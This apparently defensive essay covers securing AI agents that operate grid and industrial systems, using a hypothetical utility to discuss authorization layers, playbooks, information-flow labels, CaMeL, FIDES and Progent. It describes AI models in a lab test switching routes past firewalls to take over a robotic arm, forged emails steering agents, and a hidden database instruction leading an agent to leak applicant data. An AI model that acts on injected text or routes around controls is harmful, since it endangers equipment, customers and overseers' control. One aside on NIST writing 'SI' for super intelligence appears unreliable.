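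These standards protect the bulk power system, which broadly means large generators and high-voltage transmission. They mostly exclude local distribution, so the example's solar caps would probably fall outside them. Where the standards do apply, they would not keep an agent out, since a utility could comply by listing the agent's connection and writing down a reason for it. The rule on multifactor authentication applies to interactive remote access, which the standards' glossary defines as access that a person initiates, excluding communication between systems. The rule may not cover an agent that starts its own sessions, because it is unclear which description fits.

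Requirements elsewhere vary by sector and country. After ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to shut down its fuel pipeline for several days in 2021, the US Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline operators to segment their networks so that OT could keep running safely if IT was compromised. The European Union's NIS2 directive requires operators in energy, water and telecommunications to manage cyber risk but doesn't prescribe a network layout. The US Environmental Protection Agency withdrew a 2023 requirement for states to check water utilities' cybersecurity after several states and two industry associations challenged it in court.

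### A laboratory test with AI attackers

Booz Allen, a consulting company that sells cybersecurity services, tested how well a segmented industrial network resists attacks by AI. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, that imitates a factory. It has hundreds of IT and OT devices in layered zones, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The testers gave frontier models the boundaries of the subnetworks but no code, engineering documents or guidance on OT. The models had to wait for a person's approval before taking any physical action.

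The models achieved all eight objectives, and in the last test one took control of the robotic arm and moved it. Pogorelec reports that one model was active in the control zone just over 16 minutes after it broke through the perimeter. Townsend (2026) reports the same result and time in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*.

Firewalls, segmentation and security software on the machines slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting blocked a remote attempt to start a motor. But the models often switched methods or found another route. They mostly did what a skilled engineer could have done, but much faster. According to Pogorelec, a single run combined work that used to take several specialists days.

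The laboratory's separation matched good practice only in part. It had zones and firewalls, which is more than many real factories have, but some devices still had their default passwords. One SCADA gateway also kept authenticated sessions open to 14 devices across the factory's two process cells, including every programmable controller that the model had identified. Anyone who controlled the gateway could reach both cells, which largely defeated the boundary between them. CISA's zero trust guide instead recommends restricting communication between zones and making each zone able to run alone. The route into the control zone must also have allowed inbound traffic, or the models couldn't have sent commands. A data diode on that route would have blocked those commands, but not commands sent by any other route the models might have found.

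The test therefore shows that ordinary segmentation with common weaknesses doesn't stop a capable AI attacker for long. It is much weaker evidence about a network with one-way gateways, separate logins and no shared gateway. The 16 minutes come from one run, so they shouldn't be read as an average. The models were also attacking deliberately and were free to explore, whereas a misled operations agent has only the tools its company gave it. The test is closer to the case of an intruder who takes over the agent's computer and runs an attacking model from there. If that computer is in the buffer network, the intruder is already past the outer perimeter.

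Evidence from real intrusions is thinner but more favorable to segmentation. SANS, which sells training in industrial defense, reports that the same intrusions were "slower, louder, and easier to manage" at sites with defensible architecture, and it attributes the difference to structure rather than tools or staff. This is a qualitative judgment. Dragos described an intrusion in which Claude singled out a server linked to a water utility's control systems. Pogorelec notes that there was no evidence that the attacker reached those systems, but it is unclear how much the utility's network design contributed to that outcome.

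### Isolating a zone and running it by hand

A boundary also lets the distributor disconnect the control-room zone from everything outside if it suspects that an intruder controls the agent's computer. IEC 62443 calls this island mode and requires it at the higher security levels.

If an attack takes 16 minutes, operators have no time to find out who may order a disconnection. CISA's zero trust guide recommends defining when and where to disconnect, and authorizing named people beforehand. It also recommends reviewing incident plans at least every quarter and testing them at least once a year. Operators have to detect an attack before they can disconnect, and *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports from the SANS survey that detection of industrial incidents is getting slower.

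Isolating part of a network can cause the outage the attacker wanted if a process depends on the link that is cut. CISA says that shutting the plant down may be right if an intruder has reached a safety network, since this replaces a danger to people with a financial loss. It says the plant can keep running if the intruder is on an engineering workstation that isn't connected to anything. For cases in between, CISA suggests that operators may start with a softer boundary inside the network instead of a complete cut.

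Isolation also stops new commands without undoing old ones. If a hijacked agent has already raised the nine caps to 100%, the controllers at the solar sites will keep them there. A dispatcher can lower them from inside the isolated zone if the control room's SCADA server is trustworthy. Otherwise, someone has to visit the sites. A distributor with 2,000 capped units and 20 crews that can each visit ten a day would need ten days. The company could instead program the controllers to return to 20% whenever they lose contact with SCADA for an hour, but any radio fault that long would then cut customers' exports too.

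Few operators are confident that they could run their sites manually for long. In the SANS survey, Hinton reports, only 15% of respondents said their sites could do so for more than 48 hours, and another 40% didn't know. The OT Cyber Coalition's wording, given in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), is that 15% could "fully sustain" manual operations beyond 48 hours, so a site that could keep only its most important equipment going for a week might not count. The coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (November 2026) argues that this kind of resilience should be a central aim of US policy on AI security.

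Forty-eight hours isn't an extreme test. Pogorelec reports that attackers recently kept a gas-turbine power plant in the United Kingdom offline for four days. Security executives are more optimistic than the survey's respondents. All those who answered a separate survey cited by Hinton expected production to continue through an attack.

Other surveys report higher figures, but for less demanding questions. In a SANS survey of water utilities, 61% of facilities had confirmed by testing that they could run manually without their usual SCADA screens. In 2023, SANS found that 56% of organizations had a documented and exercised plan for running their control systems in a reduced or manual mode during an incident. Having a plan or passing a test is different from lasting more than two days, so comparing these figures with the 2026 survey doesn't show that operators have become less prepared. The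 2026 survey relies on respondents' own estimates and was sponsored by seven vendors, several of which sell tools for monitoring industrial networks.

An agent could make manual operation harder over time. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. At the distributor, the agent combines tasks that several people used to do, and after a few years nobody may remember how to match a vendor's notice, a work order and a set of voltages without it. The company could check whether staff still have these skills by switching the agent off for 48 hours in an ordinary week and having the dispatchers review the caps themselves.

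## Limiting what each agent may do, call by call

A firewall rule that lets the distributor's agent reach the SCADA server also lets through every command the agent sends there. The company can restrict those commands by authorizing each tool call separately. A program outside the model checks the caller's identity, the operation and its values, and blocks any call the rules don't permit.

A single check at login suits ordinary software better than agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that in a conventional application, permission is tied to a logged-in user and a particular record or transaction. With an agent, planning steps, retrieved documents, other agents and values written by the model come between the person's request and the final action. For example, a dispatcher who asks an agent to review export caps has not approved any particular list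 of solar units.

In July 2026, Malik and colleagues described a system that controls agents on Microsoft's own cloud network. The system checks every call and has been used daily.

### Whose authority a call carries

Agents in that system have no authority of their own. Each call carries a combined identity with three parts: a token from the person who delegated the task, the agent's own identity, and a record of the current task, such as the incident that triggered it and any time limit. The agent may do only what all three allow:

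permitted calls = user's rights ∩ agent's limits ∩ current task

Suppose the dispatcher may open breakers and change the caps on all 2,000 of the distributor's capped solar units. The agent may change the caps on only the 600 units in the northern district, and may not open breakers. This morning's task covers line 12, which has 40 units. The agent can do only what all three sets of limits allow, which is to change the caps on those 40 units, so a misled agent could not change the other 1,960 or open a breaker.

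This only works if the system identifies the user correctly. If it relies on the agent's program to report who is asking, an attacker who controls that program can name the dispatcher with the most rights. *aiAuthZ* (2026) proposes a gateway that ignores such reports. Users sign their messages with individual keys, and each tool call must cite the latest signed message in the session and gets the permissions of whoever signed it. That would probably have stopped the impersonation at ServiceNow. It could still fail when people in a control room share a session. If a dispatcher sends a message while a clerk's request is still running, the rest of that request could run with the dispatcher's permissions.

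### Two requests through five layers

Microsoft's engine first confirms that the user's token is fresh and the agent's identity is valid. It then checks the call against five layers of rules, from broadest to narrowest, and can refuse it at any layer.

Suppose the distributor builds the same layers and, for now, lets its agent set caps directly. The dispatcher has assigned a review of line 12 that is valid until 2 p.m. and covers at most ten units. The agent proposes to raise the nine caps on that line to 100%. It also proposes to raise four caps on line 30 because a forged email mentioned them.

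| Layer | The distributor's rule | Nine caps on line 12 | Four caps on line 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Platform | user and agent belong to the control-room group | pass | pass |
| 2. Tool | the agent may use SCADA | pass | pass |
| 3. Function | it may read values and set caps, but not operate breakers | pass | pass |
| 4. Parameter | units must be in the northern district, and caps between 0% and 100% | pass | pass |
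| 5. Execution context | line 12 only, ten units at most, until 2 p.m. | pass, and SCADA receives the command | refused |

Line 30 is also in the northern district, so the second request reaches the fifth layer. A request to open a breaker would have failed at the third layer.

All five layers would allow the nine caps on line 12 even if the vendor's notice about them were forged, because the request fits the task. The agent is still a confused deputy, but it can now reach far less equipment.

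At Microsoft, the parameter layer blocked more calls than any other layer. Malik and colleagues give the example of an agent permitted to query devices. Without limits on the values in its queries, it could list the entire network, which would be very useful to an attacker. The distributor's agent could similarly work through every customer's meter if its rules stopped at the third layer.

Microsoft began with a central policy and, in the fourth month, gave the job of writing the rules to the teams that own the tools. Each team keeps its policy in a file, and a reviewer has to approve any change. The median time to change a policy fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between policies fell from 8.2 to 1.4 a month. The engineers acknowledge that this relies on every team knowing enough about security to write a correct policy. At a small utility, the metering team may be two people who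 have never written a security policy.

### Why agents have to request a playbook

Microsoft's agents may read from network devices through a proxy, but the engine denies them every write to those devices, even when the request fits the task. A language model can respond differently to the same input, and hostile text can steer it. A playbook, by contrast, runs the same steps every time, so engineers can review and test it before giving it permission to write. Microsoft has more than 60 playbooks, each with its own limited permissions. Production writes in the highest tier need approval from several people, and an agent can't start that process.

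The distributor might write a playbook for returning solar units to full output after a software update:

1. Confirm that the work order is closed.
2. Raise the caps to 50% and wait ten minutes.
3. Read the voltages, and restore the old caps if any voltage is close to its limit.
4. Raise the caps to 100% and read the voltages again.

If this playbook applies to a whole line, the agent chooses only the playbook and the line. With three cap playbooks and 50 lines, it can make 150 different requests, few enough for engineers to simulate each one in advance. They couldn't simulate every possible request from an agent that can set any cap on any unit to any value.

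A forged notice could still lead an agent to request the right playbook for the wrong line. It could also lead the agent to choose the wrong playbook. Suppose the distributor has another playbook for supply shortages that lifts caps immediately, without the ten-minute wait. An attacker who poses as the transmission operator and reports a shortage might get the agent to choose it. A playbook's conditions can also fail. Step 1 offers no protection if another agent closed the work order because of the same forged email, and step 3 depends on true voltage readings.

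Microsoft's agents can write to some services, including telemetry and software development, and the distributor should be careful about granting similar access if it copies this design. An agent that could alter telemetry might cause a playbook that reads it to act on false data. If the distributor stored its playbooks and policy files in a development system, it would also have to keep its agents from writing there. Otherwise, a misled agent might submit a change to its own limits, and an inattentive reviewer might approve it.

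### Eight months of results

Over the eight months Malik and colleagues report on, the agents together performed about 450 operations a day. The engine took 3.2 milliseconds on average to check a call, and 99% of checks finished within 8.1 milliseconds. It wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. There were no unauthorized writes. The system detected and blocked 47 attempts at privilege escalation, meaning attempts to gain more access than the rules allowed.

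The figures on delay and wrong refusals are good evidence that checking every call is practical. Checking 200 calls would add less than a second to a job in which the model may take minutes. Wrong refusals matter more on long tasks. If they were independent, a task of 20 calls would have about a 6% chance of at least one. A dispatcher can accept that risk in a routine review of caps, but it could be a serious problem during a storm.

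The security figures are weaker evidence because Microsoft measured its own system and used its own rules to define which writes were unauthorized. If a forged incident report had led an agent to request a harmful playbook that the rules permitted, the resulting write would have counted as authorized. The design also barred agents from writing to any device. They made no such writes, which shows that the engine worked as intended, but a read-only login might have worked equally well.

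The count of 47 attempts would omit any attack that succeeded undetected. Some of the 47 may not have been attacks, since the engineers found that agents regularly tried to call tools outside their scope because the model had hallucinated capabilities. Even if all 47 were a fair sample of real attacks, blocking every one would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. Malik and colleagues also report no test in which an attacker studied the rules and adapted to them.

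The refusal rate fell over the eight months, which the engineers attribute to agents learning what they were allowed to do. Some of the decline may have come from teams loosening rules that blocked useful work, especially once they could change a policy in less than a day.

### Night shifts, text patterns and chains of agents

The combined identity requires the delegating person to have an active session, which is a problem when an incident happens after hours. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that agents often keep working long after the user's last message, and it considers refresh tokens an important tool for such cases. But a refresh token is a long-lived credential, so it brings back some of the risk that requiring an active session removed. The distributor has a dispatcher on duty all night, and the agent could use her session instead. It would then act with her rights on tasks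 that a colleague assigned in the afternoon and that she may not know about.

The parameter rules match patterns in text, so they can't express every restriction a company might intend. One of Microsoft's published examples blocks any environment whose name begins with "prod-", which would miss a production system called "production-east". The distributor could write a pattern that limits a cap to 100%, but not one that forbids any cap high enough to push the voltage out of range, because identifying those caps takes a calculation.

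Chains of agents are harder to secure because the engine checks each agent's calls separately and can't catch a false claim that one agent passes to another. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on identity for agents, describes an emerging standard called Transaction Tokens, which would carry the original authorization along the chain and help narrow it at each handoff. The distributor's SCADA agent could then never use more authority than the dispatcher had delegated at the start. It could still act on the email agent's false report, because a token records only what an agent may do.

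### Expiry, quotas and revocation

Short-lived credentials limit how long a theft or a mistake can do damage. The tokens stolen from Drift lasted for weeks. Elevated permissions at Microsoft, by contrast, last eight hours at most, and agents can use them only through playbooks. A credential for a single change to the caps could expire after a minute.

An attacker can use a stolen token quickly, however. NIST points to a standard called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which also requires the sender to prove that it has a private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. But an intruder on the agent's computer may be able to use the key as well.

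Quotas limit the damage while a credential is valid. Microsoft sets them for each combination of agent and tool. In the distributor's case, a rule of ten units per call would do little by itself, since a misled agent could change all 40 units on line 12 in four calls. A quota of ten units an hour would limit the agent to 30 units if the control room took three hours to notice. Four agents with that quota could together change 40 units an hour, so the SCADA server also needs a limit on the total. An attacker can also use up a quota on pointless requests, which prevents the agent from making a change that the grid needs.

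Revocation means withdrawing a permission before it expires. A policy change at Microsoft takes effect within 30 seconds of approval, but the whole process takes a median of 0.8 days, which is too slow during an attack. Disabling the agent's identity would be faster, because the engine validates it at the start of every call.

Delegation also complicates this. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a research design that treats delegations as links in a graph. If the company removes one link, a shared agent keeps its access as long as another independent path still authorizes it. This is useful when a dispatcher changes jobs but the agent still works for others on the shift. If somebody has hijacked the agent, however, the company has to remove every link at once.

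### The state of agent-identity standards

No finished NIST standard for the identity of AI agents exists yet. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, outlined a possible project on how organizations should identify agents and control their access. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a conference session in November. At that point NIST was still planning a project to demonstrate the technology. Its cybersecurity center collects comments on a rolling basis, as NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* explains. (The center now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where it used to write "AI".)

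There is more agreement on what such a standard should contain. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a digest of submissions to NIST on agent security, found wide support for unique credentials for each agent, narrowly scoped permissions and revocation at machine speed. Respondents considered NIST's existing identity guidelines the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

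Operators don't have to wait for all of this. NIST argues that the worst current habits, such as shared passwords and keys that never expire, are decades-old problems with known remedies. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens, including how to issue, verify and revoke them. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) describes the guidelines as recommendations for federal agencies and cloud providers. A utility could adopt them too, although they were not written for substations.

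The July 28, 2026, version of MCP's authorization rules, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), requires clients to send an access token with every HTTP request and servers to reject tokens issued for a different server. A thief who stole the agent's token for the email server could not use it on the SCADA server. Clients should request only the scopes they need, a scope being a named permission such as "write files". If a server refuses a call because the scope is too narrow, a client acting for a user should normally ask for a broader one. A misled agent could trigger another consent prompt this way, and a tired user might approve it.

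The rules also have large gaps. Authorization is optional in MCP, and the rules don't cover servers that run as local programs on the agent's computer and exchange text with it directly. Those servers take their credentials from the computer's settings. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* observes that protocols like MCP standardize logins and coarse scopes, while research designs control single operations. A scope for changing export caps could cover all 2,000 of the distributor's units. MCP lets a server require different scopes depending on the values in a call, so the distributor could set finer limits, but it would have to build them itself.

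The July version made some of that work easier. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), each request now includes the tool's name in its header, where a gateway can check it without reading the message body. This helps with the tool and function layers. The list of solar units and the new caps are still in the body, so a gateway that enforces the parameter layer has to read that too.

Companies can also decide centrally which tools employees may connect. An extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), declared stable in June, lets the company's own login service determine which MCP servers each employee can use, based on groups and roles. An employee could then no longer connect a work account to an unapproved server with one careless click, which is roughly how the intrusion at Vercel seems to have begun. However, the extension also connects every approved server automatically when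 the employee first logs in, so an agent may start the day with many more inputs and write tools than its first task requires.

### The dispute over write access

The safest choice is to give agents no write access. No agent then has both untrusted input and a write tool, and this option is closest to the Five Eyes agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks. But people or playbooks have to make every repair. Malik and colleagues reject this option, arguing that read-only agents have limited operational value. They also reject giving agents the same privileges as the people they serve, arguing that such agents can do unacceptable damage, and they propose playbooks as a compromise.

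In a companion paper, *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, Malik (2026), one of the same engineers, describes an execution agent that applies repairs to Microsoft's production network. The agent can operate at one of five levels of autonomy. At level 0 it only suggests actions, at level 3 it acts without human involvement in approved categories of incident, and at level 4 it may refine its own procedures. Agents move up based on measures such as their success rate, and the system automatically demotes them if too many repairs fail. Malik reports that agents resolved over 90% of incidents with well-understood causes, in minutes instead of hours. Fewer than 5% of cases involved an unnecessary repair, and none of those had an effect visible to customers.

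The two papers are compatible if the execution agent makes its changes through playbooks. But Level 4 is hard to reconcile with that arrangement, because an agent that can revise a playbook has some control over what the playbook writes. It is unclear how much of the network, if any, operates at that level.

The papers also differ on how an agent earns trust. Malik bases promotion on past performance, whereas Malik and colleagues bar agents from authorizing their own high-risk operations "regardless of their functional correctness history". The stricter rule makes more sense where attacks are a concern, because an agent could handle a thousand genuine incident reports correctly and still act on the first forged one. Neither paper reports having tested for this failure.

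Write access is more useful to an operator when delays do more harm. Network failures can spread within seconds, and engineers can often undo a bad change by restoring a saved configuration, so Microsoft has good reason to want fast repairs. The distributor has much less reason to want them. Suppose each of the nine solar units can export 5 kilowatts. Raising the caps from 20% to 100% adds at most 36 kilowatts, so if a dispatcher takes three hours to approve the change, customers lose at most 108 kilowatt-hours of exports, worth perhaps $10 or $20. Raising the caps wrongly on a bright day could do more damage than that to the appliances in one kitchen.

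Lowering a cap by mistake costs a customer some income but doesn't damage appliances. The distributor could therefore let the agent request the playbook for lowering caps without approval, but require a dispatcher to approve the one for raising them. The playbook for lowering caps would still need a quota, because an attacker who got the agent to lower all 2,000 caps from 100% to 20% at noon could remove up to 8 megawatts of supply at once.

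## Keeping untrusted content away from powerful tools

Playbooks and quotas limit how much the distributor's agent can change, but a stranger's email can still prompt the change. Information-flow rules address this by limiting which content may influence the actions that the agent's permissions allow. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, explains that such rules matter because unsafe behavior can come from the influence a piece of content has, not only from the content itself. For example, a forged notice in the agent's context is harmless until it affects a command.

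### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control is an idea from the 1970s. Every piece of data gets a label, and anything derived from that data inherits it. The simplest scheme has two labels, trusted and untrusted, and a mixture takes the lower one:

- trusted + trusted = trusted
- trusted + untrusted = untrusted

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents. It is hard to tell which parts of its context a model used, so the model's output gets the combined label of everything the model read. A program outside the model then checks each sensitive tool call. The strictest version allows a call only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted.

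Suppose the distributor's agent reads the dispatcher's task, which is trusted, and a vendor's email, which is not. Any call the agent then writes to raise the nine caps is untrusted, so the program blocks it. The program doesn't check whether the email looks suspicious, so it blocks the call whether the email is a clumsy forgery, a skillful one, or a genuine notice.

Finer labels make the rule more precise. A company can require a message's recipient to come from a trusted source but let the text come from anywhere. A label can also list everyone who might have written the data, and the label on combined data then lists the possible writers of every part. The distributor could let caps depend only on data from its dispatchers and one named vendor. Secrecy labels list the permitted readers instead, and only people allowed to read every part may read the combined data. If dispatchers and engineers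 may read a network diagram, and dispatchers and a vendor may read a fault report, only dispatchers may read a summary of both.

The program that runs the tools has to supply the labels. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study in which one planted line defeated a naive source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged.

### A reader without tools

Under the strict rule, an agent would lose its sensitive tools as soon as it opened its first email. Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern of 2023 avoids this by using two models. As *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) defines it, one model has tools but never sees untrusted data, and the other processes untrusted data but has no tools. The distributor could call them the actor and the reader, and use them like this:

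1. The dispatcher asks the actor to review the caps on line 12.
2. The actor requests the vendor's latest notice. The surrounding program fetches the email but shows the actor only a name for it, such as "notice 1".
3. The reader receives the email and a form with two fields: a work order, chosen from the 30 that are open for solar updates, and a yes or no for whether the update is complete.
4. The program rejects any answer that doesn't fit the form.
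5. The actor receives the form, looks up the solar units in the work order, checks the voltages and decides whether to request the playbook.

Hidden instructions in the email may take over the reader completely, but the reader can only fill in the form. The form has 30 × 2 = 60 possible answers, and none of them mentions a breaker. Engineers could test the actor on all 60.

The original agent had 12 untrusted inputs and eight write tools, which made 96 input-tool pairs. Two of those inputs, the readings from solar units and from meters, are already numbers. If the reader turns the other ten into form fields and the actor sees all 12, there are still 96 pairs, but none carries a sentence that could give the actor a new task. To reduce the number, the company also has to limit which fields each tool may depend on. It might allow four for the export-cap tool (the vendor's confirmation, the contractor's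 report and the two kinds of reading) and two for each of the other seven tools, which leaves 4 + 7 × 2 = 18 pairs. A program has to enforce those limits, because a model that sees all 12 fields can't be relied on to ignore the disallowed ones.

One of the 18 is the forged vendor notice. Costa and colleagues suggest that a company could let sensitive actions depend on a yes or no taken from untrusted text, since a single bit is unlikely to carry a prompt injection. That is reasonable protection against hidden instructions, but here a forger only needs to get a false "yes" onto the form. If the form asked for a unit's rated output, it would also accept an email's false claim of 50 kilowatts instead of 5.

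### Fixing the plan before reading anything

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design from 2025, builds on the same split. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the model with the tools sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and it writes a complete program before the agent reads any untrusted data. An interpreter then runs the program and passes untrusted text to the reader. It also tracks where each value came from and checks the company's rules at every tool call.

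For line 12, the program might go through the closed work orders, ask the reader whether the vendor confirmed each update, and request the playbook if the answer is yes and the voltages are within limits. No email can add a step to that program. This guarantee assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, so it doesn't cover a hostile tool description, which the planning model reads before it writes the program.

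An email can still affect which of the existing steps run. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) calls this branch steering. The paper adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where a plan needs about 40 branches to cover what might appear. An attacker could put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, so that the plan's own step for dismissing such notices sends the agent to a malicious website. The forged vendor notice steers the distributor's plan in the same way.

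The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together, even if each one runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent queried a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. A database record contained a hidden instruction, and the coordinator pasted a summary that included this instruction into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The same thing could happen if the distributor's email agent writes a summary and another agent pastes it into the SCADA agent's task.

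Their remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The database attack proves that the vulnerability exists, but the 0.2% rate suggests that the benchmark's standard attacks rarely exploit it.

### Deciding what to read along the way

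FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the agent plan one step at a time and stores untrusted results in named variables. The planning model can pass a variable to another tool unread, have a separate reader model extract something from it, or open it. Opening a variable makes the planning model's context untrusted, and FIDES then blocks the planning model's sensitive tool calls.

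The team tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings and instructions hidden in the data. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a plain agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none with the rules on. The last result is partly due to the setup. The team labeled as untrusted every field that any of the benchmark's attacks used, whereas a real company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will choose.

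The rules also stopped legitimate work. With no attack under way, the agents completed these shares of the tasks:

| Setting | Plain agent | Plain agent with label rules | FIDES with label rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Many of the banking failures occurred because the rules worked as intended. A task might be to read a file and follow the payment instructions in it, which the rules forbid. Other failures occurred because the model mishandled variables. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, helped and raised the travel figure from 41% to 68%.

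Some of the same researchers later argued that such comparisons are unfair to label rules, because real products already ask a person to approve consequential actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts approvals. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, a plain agent needed an average of 48.2 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, the same agent with label rules needed 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8. The paper's new agent, Prudentia, takes the label rules into account when planning. It finished 59.1% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the plain agent.

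Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data, which relabels it as trusted. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. The distributor's dispatcher could endorse a vendor's notice once instead of approving nine caps. But if the notice is forged, her endorsement removes the label that would have blocked it. The experiment had no human participants and assumed that a person would stop every attack and approve every legitimate request.

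### Rules that tighten automatically

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) controls tool calls without tracking what influenced them. Its rules cover tool names and arguments, much like the function and parameter layers in Microsoft's access engine, except that a language model writes a new set for each task. After each tool result, the model may propose a change to the rules. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new rules would permit any call that the old ones didn't. Progent immediately applies a change that tightens the rules but requires approval for one that loosens them.

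Progent therefore guarantees that the agent's powers cannot grow unless somebody approves it. Only 6% of the changes in the AgentDojo tests needed approval. However, if the rules already allow the agent to raise caps on line 12, a forged notice can still lead it to do so.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and 1.0% against one with Progent. On another benchmark, ASB, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which presents a competing system, also reports no successful attacks against Progent with handwritten rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the guarantee depends on those rules, which are easy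 to get wrong. It adds that hostile text in a tool result may lead the model to propose looser ones.

### At most two of three

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) needs no special software. It says that, within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

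An agent that needs all three should have a person's approval or another reliable check. The distributor's original agent has all three. After the split, the reader processes untrustworthy email and may see private data, but it can't change anything. The actor can access and change a sensitive system, so it should receive no untrustworthy input. The rule doesn't settle whether the reader's form counts as untrustworthy input. If it doesn't count, the actor could act on a forged notice without breaking the rule.

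Meta gives no measurements for the rule and warns that following it isn't enough, partly because people may confirm a warning without reading it. Still, a security team could use the rule to review a proposed single agent in one meeting and find that it needs a redesign.

### How much work the protection prevents

Other teams have rerun CaMeL and Progent on AgentDojo, mostly to compare them with their own systems. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran the released code on 629 attack cases and 97 harmless tasks. *Kairos* (2026) tested them with several models, and the second row below gives the results for one of those models.

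| Rerun | CaMeL: attacks that succeeded | CaMeL: harmless tasks completed | Progent: attacks that succeeded | Progent: harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 0.0% | 29.9% | 3.8% | 60.8% |
| *Kairos* | 0.4% | 40.4% | 5.4% | 82.1% |

In both reruns, CaMeL stops nearly every attack but finishes about half as many tasks as Progent. The completion rates depend heavily on the model and setup, and a team with a competing product has little reason to tune rival systems well.

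*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) reports a harder test, in which attacks tamper with the user's task instead of replacing it. These attacks are closer to a false vendor notice. The paper's version of CaMeL required important arguments, such as a recipient or an amount, to come from trusted fields. Between 1% and 2% of attacks succeeded, but the agents completed only about 13% of tasks.

Where the checks sit also matters. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted both designs to agents that run shell commands, and neither adaptation clearly reduced attacks. The Progent adaptation also cut completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. These results apply to the adaptations, not to the designs in general, but an operator who adds a simplified version to an existing agent might do no better.

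The losses are worst when the agent can't plan its work in advance. For *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built 60 tasks in which the agent must change its plan and follow a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. They report severe losses for CaMeL, which depends on its initial plan, and a sharp decline for Progent, because accurate rules are difficult to write for a larger set of tools. They count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring replanning. Costa and colleagues use a broader definition and find that over 40% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks depend on what the agent reads, so the two teams disagree about how much AgentDojo overstates how well fixed plans work.

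Willison quotes a 2025 paper on design patterns for agents, by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, which says openly that the patterns deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. The distributor doesn't need its agent to do that. A review of export caps follows much the same steps every morning, so engineers could have the program written once, test it and reuse it. It would then be close to a playbook, with a language model needed only to read the mail. A fixed plan would often fail when diagnosing an unfamiliar fault, because each finding determines where to look next.

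### Labels that spread and rules that need writing

Labels that mark content as untrusted tend to spread until they are useless, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion. If one item in ten is untrusted, a context of 20 items has an 88% chance of containing at least one untrusted item. Shah and Kathrotia explain that summaries make the problem worse because a single untrusted item marks the whole summary as untrusted. They suggest summarizing trusted and untrusted material separately.

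The distributor would have this problem from the start. Readings from customers' solar units come from equipment that outsiders can reach, so a strict labeler would mark them untrusted, and the agent could never act on the output of the units it manages. Someone has to decide which untrusted data is good enough for each action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that authenticated sources might justify more permissive rules. If a vendor digitally signed its notices, an attacker without the vendor's key could not forge them, but one who had broken into the vendor still could.

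Someone also has to decide whether to trust each field separately. The distributor might trust a work order's number, which its own system assigns, but not the contractor's notes in the same record. If an administrator labels the whole maintenance system as trusted, every later check will treat those notes as the company's own and let them through. A small utility may have thousands of fields and nobody assigned to sort them.

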